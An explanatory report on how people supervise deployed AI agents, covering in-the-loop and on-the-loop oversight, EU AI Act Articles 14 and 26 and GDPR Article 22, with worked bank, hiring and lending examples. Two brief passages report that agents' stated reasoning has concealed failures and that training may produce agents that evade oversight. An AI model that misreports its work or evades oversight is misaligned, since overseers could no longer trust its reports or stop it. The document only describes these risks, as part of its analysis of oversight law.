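# Human supervision of deployed AI agents: what the law requires, how industries do it, and whether it works

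## What does it mean to supervise an AI agent, and why does the law ask for it?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools, for instance by sending messages, moving money or steering a vehicle. Supervising one means that at least one person follows what it does, judges whether the work is going well, and can step in. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, defines oversight in much the same way. It also warns that adding a person to the process does not by itself improve the results, and that organisations should not use that person to deflect blame.

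There is no settled definition of an AI agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), acknowledges this and lists common features instead: some independent planning, deciding and acting, over multiple steps, towards a goal set by a user. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU AI Act doesn't define the word either. In that paper's working description, an agent breaks a goal into smaller tasks, uses outside software, carries out intermediate steps without asking about each one, changes things outside itself, and adjusts its plan to the results. *Mind the Gap* (Jego, 2026) compared eleven regulatory instruments and industry frameworks and found that legal definitions regularly confuse a model's capability with the architecture of the system around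 it. The architecture matters more for supervision because it includes the agent's tools, which set the limit on what can go wrong.

### A bank's hardship agent

A bank might let an AI agent handle hardship requests. A customer writes that her employer has cut her shifts and that she cannot make the loan payment due on the first of the month. The agent reads the message, opens her account, checks her payment history and recent salary deposits against the bank's hardship policy, and grants or refuses a delay. It then updates the loan record and sends her a letter.

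The case is invented, but CU Times' *Why Skip-a-Pay Is the Best Test for Agentic AI in Financial Services* (2026), an American trade press article, lists hardship deferrals among the uses of AI agents that financial institutions are beginning to explore. The article recommends that the AI conduct the conversation while a separate engine applies fixed eligibility rules and logs each check. That makes the decision itself much easier to inspect. But the AI still has to interpret what the customer wrote, and fixed rules work poorly for a customer whose hardship fits none of them. The EDPS gives undocumented hardship as an example of a case that an automated welfare system should pass to a human.

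Such an agent has a provider, which develops it and puts it on the market under its own name, and a deployer, which uses it in its own work. Here the provider is a software company and the deployer is the bank, though a bank that builds its own agent can be both. Another company often supplies the underlying language model, and Nannini and colleagues note that EU law attaches separate duties to the model and to the agent built on it.

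Under this division, the provider largely determines whether the agent has a pause button and a readable log, and the deployer chooses who supervises the agent, for how many hours and with what authority. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in a position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, that the burden of oversight now falls almost entirely on users, who are often told to check the output but get very little help doing so.

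### Before the act, during it, or afterwards

A loan officer could supervise the hardship agent in three ways. The officer is a human in the loop if the agent prepares a decision and waits for the officer to approve it. The officer is a human on the loop if the agent sends out decisions by itself while the officer watches and can interrupt. In after-the-fact review, the officer reads all or a sample of the week's files on Friday to see what the agent did.

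Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, think the image of a loop hides the real difference between a person "in" the loop and a person "on" it, which is causal. A person in the loop works as a gate, because no decision happens without their contribution. A person on the loop works as a switch, able to redirect a process that otherwise runs without them. Baum and Laux place the border between levels five and six of an engineering scale of automation from 2000. At level five the computer acts if the human approves, and at level six it acts unless the human objects within a limited time. The scale presents this as one more step in automation, but it changes what happens when the loan officer is off sick. The customer's request waits in a queue under an approval rule, whereas under a ten-minute veto window the refusal goes out without anyone having read it.

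Baum and Laux class periodic review as a delayed version of the on-the-loop position. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) gives an example from teaching, in which tutors read transcripts of students' conversations with an AI and give feedback on its answers. A review on Friday can improve the bank's decisions the following week, but for a customer who received her letter on Monday, the most the bank can do is reopen the case. If the bank holds all the letters until the officer has looked at them, the review is no longer after the fact. The EDPS regards real-time supervision as the most consequential because a person can still intervene before the output takes effect.

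Each position has its own weakness. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), approval turns into rubber-stamping when the volume rises, and people who watch become less vigilant over time. Reviewing overall performance can handle any volume but reveals harm to an individual late. The same work suggests combining the positions according to the stakes, and most real arrangements do combine them.

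A single person may also hold different positions towards different parts of one system. In an example from Baum and Laux, a driver has to confirm each lane change and can override the car's choice of route, but cannot intervene in emergency braking because it happens too quickly. A person can, however, adjust the braking thresholds beforehand. Similarly, a bank can set a limit in advance on the length of any delay its agent may grant.

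### Why an agent is harder to supervise than a score

A loan officer can check the single number from a credit-scoring system against the file and agree or disagree with it. The hardship agent's refusal comes at the end of a chain of steps, and the mistake may be in any of them. Suppose the agent opened the customer's old savings account by mistake, found no fall in her salary credits there, and applied the policy correctly to what it found. The summary on the officer's screen and the letter would still be coherent, because the only error was the choice of account several steps earlier.

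*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes the general point that a user who approves a high-level plan "cannot catch a low-level argument error". An argument is a value that the agent passes to a tool, such as that account number. Errors also grow from one step to the next. IMDA describes a supply-chain agent that invents an inventory figure at the start and then orders far too much or too little stock based on that figure.

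One remedy is to have a person approve every step. This could be done for the hardship agent, which takes only about half a dozen. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls it "impossible by construction" for an agent that plans, acts and remembers across a long task. That seems about right for an agent that works for hours, since checking every action at human speed would lose most of the benefit of using the agent.

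An agent can also act too fast for a person to watch. Mitchell and colleagues describe users faced with more intermediate actions than they can meaningfully review, arriving faster than they can read. An officer in that situation depends on alarms, which must distinguish bad actions from merely unusual ones to be useful, and nearly all hardship requests are unusual. Asking the agent what it did isn't a safe substitute. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents' stated reasoning did not reflect what had driven their actions, and their reports concealed failures. Even Friday's review needs a record of the actions themselves, because a list of final decisions would not show that the agent had opened the wrong account.

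Agents' actions also differ in how easily they can be undone. An agent that books a meeting on the wrong day can book another, but nobody can recall an email that has reached someone outside the company. The bank can change a payment date back, but it cannot undo a loan the customer has taken elsewhere at a ruinous rate because of the refusal.

Reversibility is therefore one of the usual tests for deciding which actions need approval. IMDA reports that Dayos, a Singapore automation company, applied this test to its own IT support agent. The company scored each type of request on how severe a mistake would be, whether staff could reverse it, and whether human review at each step was realistic. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, now go through without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer must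 approve the repair. The agent may not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. These percentages come from one firm's help desk, where most of the work is harmless. A bank that sorted hardship requests the same way might find very few that could go through without approval.

Agents may also hand work to other agents. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* reserves the term "agentic AI" for systems of several coordinated agents that divide up a task and work over long periods. Suppose the bank runs a second agent for collections. The hardship agent grants the delay, but the message to the collections agent omits it, and the next morning the customer receives a letter threatening legal action. Neither agent's supervising officer is placed to notice the omission, because one sees only a correct decision and the other sees only an overdue loan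 and a standard letter.

### What the supervisor is for

The legal requirement for human supervision has two origins. One is European data-protection law. Article 15 of the 1995 EC Data Protection Directive restricted important decisions about people that were based on automated processing alone. The legal scholar Lee Bygrave, cited in *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), saw behind it a fear that a person's "data shadow" would come to count for more than the person. The other origin is the supervision of automated aircraft and industrial plants. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators' own actions uncovered the reactor core because their instruments showed an open valve as closed and no instrument showed whether water still covered the core. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge wrote that the more a system does by itself, the less practised its operator is when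 it fails, which she called an "irony of automation". Some three decades later, Meg Leta Jones, a technology scholar at Georgetown University, argued that policymakers still had to learn what system engineers already knew, that people and machines in such systems depend on each other.

Partly because of these mixed origins, rules that call for human supervision can serve different purposes. Crootof and colleagues count nine roles that a human in the loop might fill, including giving reasons, slowing a system down and preserving a job, and complain that policymakers rarely say which one they want. Four of the nine matter most for agents.

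The plainest reason for supervision is to catch errors. Michigan's unemployment agency ran a system called MiDAS that accused benefit claimants of fraud and, if they did not answer a questionnaire, began to take money from their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. A later audit found an error rate of 93%, compared with 44% where a human had reviewed the accusation. The lower rate is a big improvement but still very poor, and human review may not explain all of the difference, because the reviewed cases may have differed from the others in other ways.

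Dignity is a separate concern. The strong version of the argument is that a person should make important decisions about people, however good the machine is. Crootof and colleagues find a weaker version easier to accept, in which a human can listen to the customer, consider her circumstances and give her a way to contest the outcome. Both versions have force when someone is asking for debt relief, but little when an agent is scheduling sewer maintenance.

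Supervision also keeps someone answerable. Crootof and colleagues think it can be legitimate to hold the supervisor responsible if that person has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. Without these, the supervisor becomes what the researcher M.C. Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a human who absorbs the blame and so protects the system and its builders. After two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, Boeing at first blamed the pilots. Investigators then found a design flaw in the automated flight-control system, and training material that gave pilots too little information about it.

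The last of the four is the power to stop the agent. If the bank's salary data fails on a Saturday and the agent starts refusing everyone, reading the letters one at a time does little good. Someone has to notice the pattern and have a control that stops the agent.

An arrangement that serves one of these purposes may do nothing for another. Suppose the bank requires an officer to approve every refusal, and there are three hundred a day. The bank can now name a person who approved each one, but it probably has little protection against mistakes, because people readily accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it (automation bias). Baum and Laux would not call this officer an overseer. They argue that a prepared person who watches from outside the process may protect people better than someone inside it who approves decisions with little scrutiny.

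Friday's sample might reveal that the agent consistently misreads seasonal income, which an officer checking files one at a time could easily miss. But neither the sample nor the weekend stop control gives the woman whose employer cut her shifts a chance to explain her situation. She can explain it to a sympathetic employee on the telephone, but the mistake will remain if that employee has no authority to change the result.

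Britain saw that last problem in 2020, when the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and the EDPS notes that disadvantaged students fared worst. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

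## What does the EU AI Act require of those who build and use agents?

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) requires that the people who supervise high-risk uses of AI have the kind of authority that Ofqual's advisers lacked. The Act resembles a product-safety law. It bans a few practices and imposes transparency duties on a wider range of systems, but its rules on human supervision apply only to high-risk systems. Article 14 requires providers to build these systems so that people can supervise them, and Article 26 sets out whom deployers must put in charge of them.

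The Act has no separate category for agents, but its existing definitions cover them. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that an agent typically counts as an AI system because it has some form of interface. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary". *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, mentions "Agentic AI", but as an example of emerging technology in a list of codes for the bodies that assess AI systems.

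An agent's purpose and the people it affects therefore matter more than how it works inside. Nannini and colleagues advise providers to start by making a full inventory of the agent's external actions, the data it moves, the systems it connects to and the people it affects, rather than by classifying its architecture.

### How an agent becomes high-risk

The Act treats an agent as high-risk in two cases. The first is when the agent is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU safety law already covers and that needs an outside assessment, as many medical devices do. The second is when its provider intends it for one of the uses listed in Annex III, which spans eight areas, including education, employment and access to essential services.

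Hiring is one of the clearer cases. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use, and Nannini and colleagues put recruitment agents in the same category. It is less clear whether the bank's hardship agent is high-risk. Annex III covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, and lawyers could argue either way about whether deciding to delay one loan payment involves such an evaluation.

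Suppose a supermarket chain buys a hiring agent from a software company. The chain receives 1,200 applications for forty store jobs. The agent reads each CV, checks it against the job requirements, questions some applicants by chat, books interviews for 150 people and emails rejections to the other 1,050.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a consultation draft from May, the chain could not avoid the high-risk rules by having a recruiter approve each rejection. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, a law firm's commentary for employers, reports that human involvement alone does not change the classification. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, warns employers that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences a hiring decision, even when a human makes the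 final one. Another law firm, Arthur Cox, explains that because the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, that oversight cannot also take a system out of the category.

Human involvement matters in one limited way, because it can help show that a system's task is modest enough for the exemption in Article 6(3). The article exempts some Annex III systems that don't materially influence a decision. They may carry out a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already finished, detect patterns in past human decisions without replacing human judgment, or prepare material for an assessment. The law firm ADVANT Nctm cites the Commission's examples of such tasks, which include classifying documents and reorganising information. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, a system that improves finished work may refine what the person produced but may not suggest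 a substantially different outcome.

None of these exemptions applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling broadly means using personal data to evaluate things such as a person's likely performance at work, which the supermarket's agent does. A simpler agent that only sorted applications into folders by store location might be exempt.

The rules are harder to apply to agents with no particular purpose, such as the general office assistants many providers sell, which can read email, fill in forms and operate other software. Under the European Commission's draft, the intended purpose of such a system includes high-risk uses if the provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude those uses, particularly where the system's capabilities make them feasible and foreseeable. A clause in the terms of service that forbids using the agent for recruitment does not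 exclude that use if the advertising shows the agent ranking candidates. Hogan Lovells, another law firm, calls this a "very significant expansion" that could bring providers and deployers of chatbots and agentic systems under the high-risk rules.

The point about advertising is well supported, because the Act's definition of intended purpose includes promotional and sales materials. It is less clear that a provider's silence should make every foreseeable high-risk use part of the intended purpose. The Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, and has a separate concept, reasonably foreseeable misuse, for uses outside that purpose. A court might find that the draft fails to distinguish the two.

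Providers will probably respond by consistently excluding high-risk uses, which shifts the burden to customers. If the supermarket takes a general assistant whose provider has excluded recruitment and uses it to screen applicants anyway, the supermarket may itself become the provider of a high-risk system and have to satisfy all of Article 14. The original provider would normally then have to supply documentation and technical access, but the European Union's amendment removes that duty if the provider clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one. The supermarket might then have to comply without that help, which it is poorly placed to do.

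The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Addleshaw Goddard, also a law firm, still expects national authorities to follow the guidelines. According to the compliance company Secure Privacy, the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July 2026 and promised a final version by the end of the year. No final version had appeared by early December.

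### What the software company must build

The first paragraph of Article 14 requires a system to be designed, with suitable interface tools, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use (European Commission, *Article 14*, official text as consolidated on 27 July 2026). The software company therefore cannot sell the supermarket an agent without these oversight features and assume that someone will check the results. The design requirement makes oversight possible, but whether anyone at the supermarket carries it out depends on Article 26.

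Under Article 14(2), human supervision must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and in misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. It is particularly meant for risks that remain after the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy, have been met. Supervision is therefore a backstop. If the software company knows that its agent marks down applicants with career breaks, it should correct the agent rather than rely on recruiters to catch each case.

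Article 14(3) requires oversight to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. An agent that sends rejections therefore needs stronger measures than one that drafts them. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. A built-in measure might hold each rejection for 48 hours so that a recruiter can withdraw it. The provider's instructions might tell the employer to read fifty randomly chosen rejections a week.

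Article 14(4), the most specific part, requires that the system reach the deployer in a form that gives the people supervising it five abilities, "as appropriate and proportionate". The examples on the right are not legal requirements.

| What the supervisor must be able to do | What this might mean for the hiring agent |
| --- | --- |
| (a) Understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, monitor it, and detect anomalies | The recruiter knows that the agent reads foreign diplomas poorly, and gets an alert when rejections from one town double |
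| (b) Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output | Training includes real applications that the agent confidently misjudged |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | A score of 62 comes with the requirements the agent thought unmet and the lines of the CV it relied on |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The recruiter can move a rejected applicant to the interview list, and the agent cannot move her back |
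| (e) Intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure | One control stops all outgoing messages and shows who has already received what |

Point (b) requires only that supervisors can remain aware of automation bias, not that they can resist it. Experiments on this bias give reason to doubt that being aware of it is enough to resist it.

Points (d) and (e) are harder to satisfy for an agent than for a scoring tool. A recruiter can simply ignore a score, but reversing a rejection means writing to the applicant again, and there may be no job left to offer her once the chain has filled all forty. An agent is also harder to stop safely. A factory robot is usually safe when it stands still, but a hiring agent that halts after sending 400 of its 1,050 emails leaves 650 people without an answer, and may leave interview slots booked for applicants who haven't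 been told. The provider therefore has to decide in advance what a safe state is.

Nannini and colleagues add a concern specific to agents, that reinforcement learning (training by reward) may produce an agent that evades oversight. This is a good reason to put the stop control where the agent can't access it.

Article 14(5) applies only to remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that picks out faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers two checks disproportionate. This is a large exception, because police and border forces are among the most obvious users of these systems.

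### What the supermarket must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the deployer's duties. The central one is to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. For the supermarket, competence probably means a recruiter who knows what store work involves and can recognise a good applicant with an odd CV. Training has to cover this particular agent and its known weaknesses. Authority means the recruiter can overturn a rejection or stop the agent without first persuading a manager who wants the jobs filled quickly.

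The Act does not define "support", but the term presumably covers time to read the files, since even a competent recruiter can do little for a rejected applicant without that time.

The July 2026 amendment left this duty unchanged but weakened the AI literacy duty in Article 4. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Article 4 now calls for measures that support its development, and expressly does not require providers and deployers to guarantee any individual's level. The people who supervise a high-risk agent will still need the competence that Article 26 requires, though an employer could misread the amendment as a general relaxation.

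The supermarket must also follow the provider's instructions for use. If these require it to review a sample of fifty rejections each week, it must do so, but it can decide who reads them and how to organise the work. To the extent that it controls the input data, it must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. An old job description that demands a driving licence for a checkout job could fail that test even if the agent makes no mistakes.

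Suppose that in the third week, while monitoring the agent, a recruiter notices that no applicant with a career break of more than a year has reached an interview. If this gives the chain reason to think that the agent, used as instructed, presents a risk to people's fundamental rights, it must suspend the agent. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the national market surveillance authority, which enforces product rules, without undue delay. People then have to read the remaining applications, which would be difficult for an employer that dismissed most of its recruiters when it bought the agent. Financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules that already apply to them.

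The supermarket chain must keep any logs the agent generates that are under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. If the agent runs on its provider's servers, the chain might not control the logs. Without a contract that secures access, it might have to answer a complaint with a copy of the rejection email and no record of how the agent reached the decision.

The chain must tell applicants that a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. If it also used the agent in its workplaces, for example to choose staff for promotion, it would first have to inform the affected workers and their representatives. Neither requirement obliges anyone to reconsider a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, separately covers solely automated decisions.

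Deployers that breach Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Standard Intelligence's handbook for deployers. Providers that do not meet Article 14 face the same limit. For large companies, the limit is the higher figure, so one with a turnover of €2 billion could in theory be fined €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies, it is the lower figure, and in 2026 the European Union extended this rule to "small mid-caps", the next size up.

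Which authority is responsible depends partly on who made the model. The Commission's AI Office has exclusive power over the software company if that company or its group developed both the hiring agent and the model it uses. If the model came from outside the group, a national authority is responsible for the software company. The supermarket answers to its national authority in both cases, because the AI Office's exclusive power covers deployers only if they are also the provider or belong to the same group.

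### When the duties begin

None of this applies yet to the supermarket or its supplier. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start of the high-risk rules, and many web pages still give that date, but an EU amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed it. Articles 6, 14 and 26 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of a use in Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because of product law. The main reasons the legislators gave for the delay were that technical standards and other guidance were late and that national authorities were set up late.

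The Act's transparency rules were not postponed. Since 2 August 2026, they have applied to agents that talk to people, so applicants who answer the hiring agent's questions should learn that they are dealing with an AI system.

Under Article 111(2), the high-risk rules apply to an agent already on the market before their starting date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the amendment's preamble, having one unit on the market by then is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. If the software company lawfully sells its first hiring agent in November 2027, it can keep selling that model after the rules start in December without meeting Article 14, as long as the design remains unchanged. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

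This rule suits agents less well than machines that are finished when they leave the factory. Providers of agents revise the instructions, connect new tools and replace the underlying model, sometimes within weeks. A new model that changes which applicants the agent rejects looks like a significant change in design, but the amendment leaves this unclear. Until someone clarifies it, providers have an incentive to launch early and describe later changes as minor.

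The rules for agents in regulated products are also uncertain. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law protects people at least as well as the Act does, and it may limit the Act's requirements there, including Article 14. The supervision rules for an agent inside a medical device could then come mostly from medical device law.

### What the two articles leave open

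Neither article contains a general requirement that a person approve each of an agent's actions. Article 14(5) is good evidence that the legislators left this out deliberately, since it does require two people to confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it. The rest of Article 14 is compatible with a human on the loop, because a supervisor who "reverses" an output or "interrupts" a system may be stepping in after the system has acted.

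Article 14(4)(d) gives the supervisor the power to disregard the output "in any particular situation", but that power is of little use once the agent has done something irreversible. Because oversight measures must also match the risk, an approval gate may be the only adequate measure for such actions. A rejection email is partly reversible, and the 48-hour delay would probably be enough while the jobs are still open, provided that somebody looks at the queue.

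The Act also sets no limit on how many agents or decisions one person may oversee. A recruiter who spent an entire seven-hour working day on the 1,050 rejections would have 24 seconds for each applicant. It would be hard to call that effective oversight of individual decisions, but the recruiter could not cite a limit in the Act, and the employer could reply that it relies on samples and alerts. Articles 14 and 26 also don't specify what share of errors a supervisor should catch, or require anyone to measure it. An authority would have to base its case on general terms such as "effectively" and "necessary support".

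Arthur Cox reports that the draft guidelines assess complex and agentic systems as a whole when deciding whether they are high-risk. A provider could not therefore avoid that classification by splitting the hiring agent into a harmless CV reader and a harmless email sender. For supervision, this leaves open whether one recruiter has to understand both agents and who is responsible for noticing an error in the handover between them.

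Technical standards should eventually answer some of this. Once the EU's Official Journal has listed a standard as harmonised, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the matching requirement. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline with updates to October 2026, the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards for high-risk systems in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One standard, on quality management for providers, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

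The draft standard on human oversight, logging and transparency is provisionally numbered prEN 18229-1. Nannini and colleagues report that it was still a working draft in early 2026 and had not yet gone out for public comment. CEN and CENELEC were aiming to finish the standards in the last quarter of that year. Nannini and colleagues expect this one to cover autonomous multi-step systems, because a standard for Article 14 could hardly avoid them. But they also cite a report in which The Future Society, a policy organisation, concluded that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

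Outsiders cannot easily judge who is right, since confidentiality rules cover the drafts. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, raised the secrecy of the process with the Commission. The amended Act also obliges the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, separate from the draft guidelines on classification. In the meantime, Spain's guide to implementing Article 14 gives providers more practical guidance.

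### Agents whose behaviour drifts

Nannini and colleagues argue that a high-risk agent cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements if its behaviour drifts, or changes during use, in ways that cannot be traced. For example, the hiring agent might keep notes on which of its suggestions the recruiters accept. If it invites several applicants with career breaks to interviews in January and the recruiters happen to hire none of them, it might be rejecting similar applicants immediately by April, even though no engineer has changed it.

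The Act does not forbid such changes, and its definition of an AI system expressly allows for "adaptiveness after deployment". Nannini and colleagues identify a difficulty in determining where anticipated adaptation ends and "substantial modification" begins. A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original conformity assessment (its check that the system meets the requirements) and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A substantially modified high-risk system needs a new assessment. Nobody can tell whether an agent has been substantially modified without being able to trace how its behaviour has changed.

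Article 14 strengthens the argument because it requires that a supervisor be able to understand the agent's capacities and limitations and detect anomalies. The recruiter's training described the agent as it was in January. If she has no record of how it used to treat career breaks, its behaviour in April will look normal to her.

A provider could argue, with some justification, that Article 14(4) requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and that no one can trace every shift in a language model's behaviour. The article requires an understanding of the *relevant* capacities and limitations, which is less than an explanation of why the agent changed. The software company could run the same 200 archived applications through the agent every month. If 30 results changed in April, the recruiter would know that the agent's behaviour had shifted and could see which applicants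 had fared worse, even if no engineer could find the cause. She could then have the agent's notes erased or stop using it. The test would miss changes that the archive doesn't capture, such as changes in how the agent questions people by chat.

The qualification applies to the fourth paragraph, though, and does not weaken the first, which requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively. The third paragraph calls for measures that match the agent's autonomy, so a more autonomous agent needs more oversight. Proportionality might excuse the software company from recording the cause of every change, but it is hard to see how it could excuse the company from knowing whether an agent that rejects job applicants still behaves roughly as it did when the company assessed it.

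The conclusion of Nannini and colleagues therefore seems right for drift that nobody can detect, and too strong if "untraceable" includes drift that people can measure but not explain. Many providers may find it cheaper to reduce drift than to trace it, by fixing the model version and clearing the agent's memory between rounds of hiring.

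## When must a person make or review a decision about someone?

The AI Act's supervision rules depend on what a system is for, but several other laws, some of which already apply, depend on what happened to a particular person. Most of these laws treat a loan refusal the same way whether it came from an agent or a decades-old scoring formula. They deal with how much of a part a human had in the refusal, or whether the applicant can have a human review it.

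Suppose a lender uses an agent to handle applications for personal loans. The agent reads the application and three months of bank statements, obtains a credit score and recommends an outcome. Approvals take effect automatically, but refusals go to a clerk, so the lender tells its regulator that a person makes every refusal. The clerk sees the applicant's name, a two-line reason and a button marked "confirm", and handles sixty refusals an hour. Last month the clerk overturned four out of about 8,400.

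### The European bar on solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU held that this right is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

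The prohibition has three exceptions. A firm may make a solely automated decision if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. A firm that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. The exceptions are narrower for sensitive data, such as health data.

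If one of these exceptions applies, a person has to step in only when the applicant asks; otherwise, a person must take a real part in the decision before the applicant is refused. Most lenders would probably try the contract exception, but its scope is uncertain. In joint guidelines adopted in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities interpret "necessary" strictly, so the exception does not apply if a less intrusive method would work as well. A lender that already employs clerks would therefore have some trouble explaining why it cannot use them.

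*OQ v Land Hessen*, usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, also held that a score can itself count as the decision. A lender had refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

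The Court disagreed. The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse loans in almost all cases, and the Court ruled that calculating the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, the agency would owe people no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how the agency had reached the score. The judgment had effects well beyond credit, leading the Dutch state secretaries for finance to question whether the tax administration's profiling was lawful.

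If the lender in the example buys its scores from outside, the company that calculates them may therefore need its own exception. The clerk's position is less clear. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reads the judgment as covering banks whose staff take part but nearly always follow the score. That goes a little further than the Court did, since it ruled on the agency's score and did not examine what bank employees did with it. The Court was also worried about a gap because three parties were involved, whereas a lender that runs its own agent has the information it needs to explain a refusal. But a court could deal with this lender without extending the SCHUFA reasoning, by finding that the clerk had no real part in the decision.

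A later case, decided in February 2025, strengthened the right to an explanation. A woman had been refused a €10-a-month phone contract because of an Austrian credit assessment. The Court held that people have a right to learn the procedure and principles actually used on their data, and that giving them a complex formula is not enough. If an agent read an applicant's bank statements, the lender would have to explain what in them counted against the applicant.

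### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the new wording would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, moved away from that wording. Its explanatory note from April, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a compromise that keeps the prohibition and its exceptions but clarifies in the preamble that a solely automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have taken it. This would help the lender a great deal, because having clerks who could make the decision would no longer count against its use of the contract exception.

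The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Parliament is expected to settle its own in February, according to the German news report *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), and final negotiations cannot start before then (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Article 22 therefore still applies in its original form.

### Telling involvement from a rubber stamp

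The GDPR does not specify how much a human must do before a decision is no longer "solely" automated. Under the 2018 guidelines, human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. A firm cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement.

The best-known test of this came from drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on several of their cases in April 2023. In one, Uber had closed drivers' accounts after its software flagged signs of fraud. Uber argued that employees on a specialist risk team in Kraków had looked at each case, and that two of them had to agree before an account was closed. The lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court concluded that the human involvement was not much more than a symbolic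 act. It found that Uber had not shown what the employees were qualified to judge or what they had actually contributed, and that nobody had spoken to the drivers before closing their accounts.

Two signatures did not help Uber because the court looked for evidence of what the signatories had done and expected Uber to supply it. That expectation matters a lot because a driver cannot know whether someone in Kraków spent an hour on the file or ten seconds. Later in 2023, an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to give drivers the information they were owed.

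In the Ola ruling, the court treated the company's use of fraud scores and earnings profiles to allocate rides as automated decision-making, and required Ola to explain it. A single ride matters little, but a driver who regularly gets worse rides loses income without ever receiving a formal refusal.

The drivers built these cases on requests for their own data. The Commission's package would also let companies refuse access requests made for purposes other than data protection, and a driver preparing a lawsuit might be refused on that ground. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports on a European Trade Union Institute study, which concludes that the package weakens the data protection rights of all workers in the EU. A May draft from the Council of the EU (2026) would instead require the company to show that the person making the request had an abusive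 intention. That is better for drivers, though they and the companies would surely argue about what counts as abusive.

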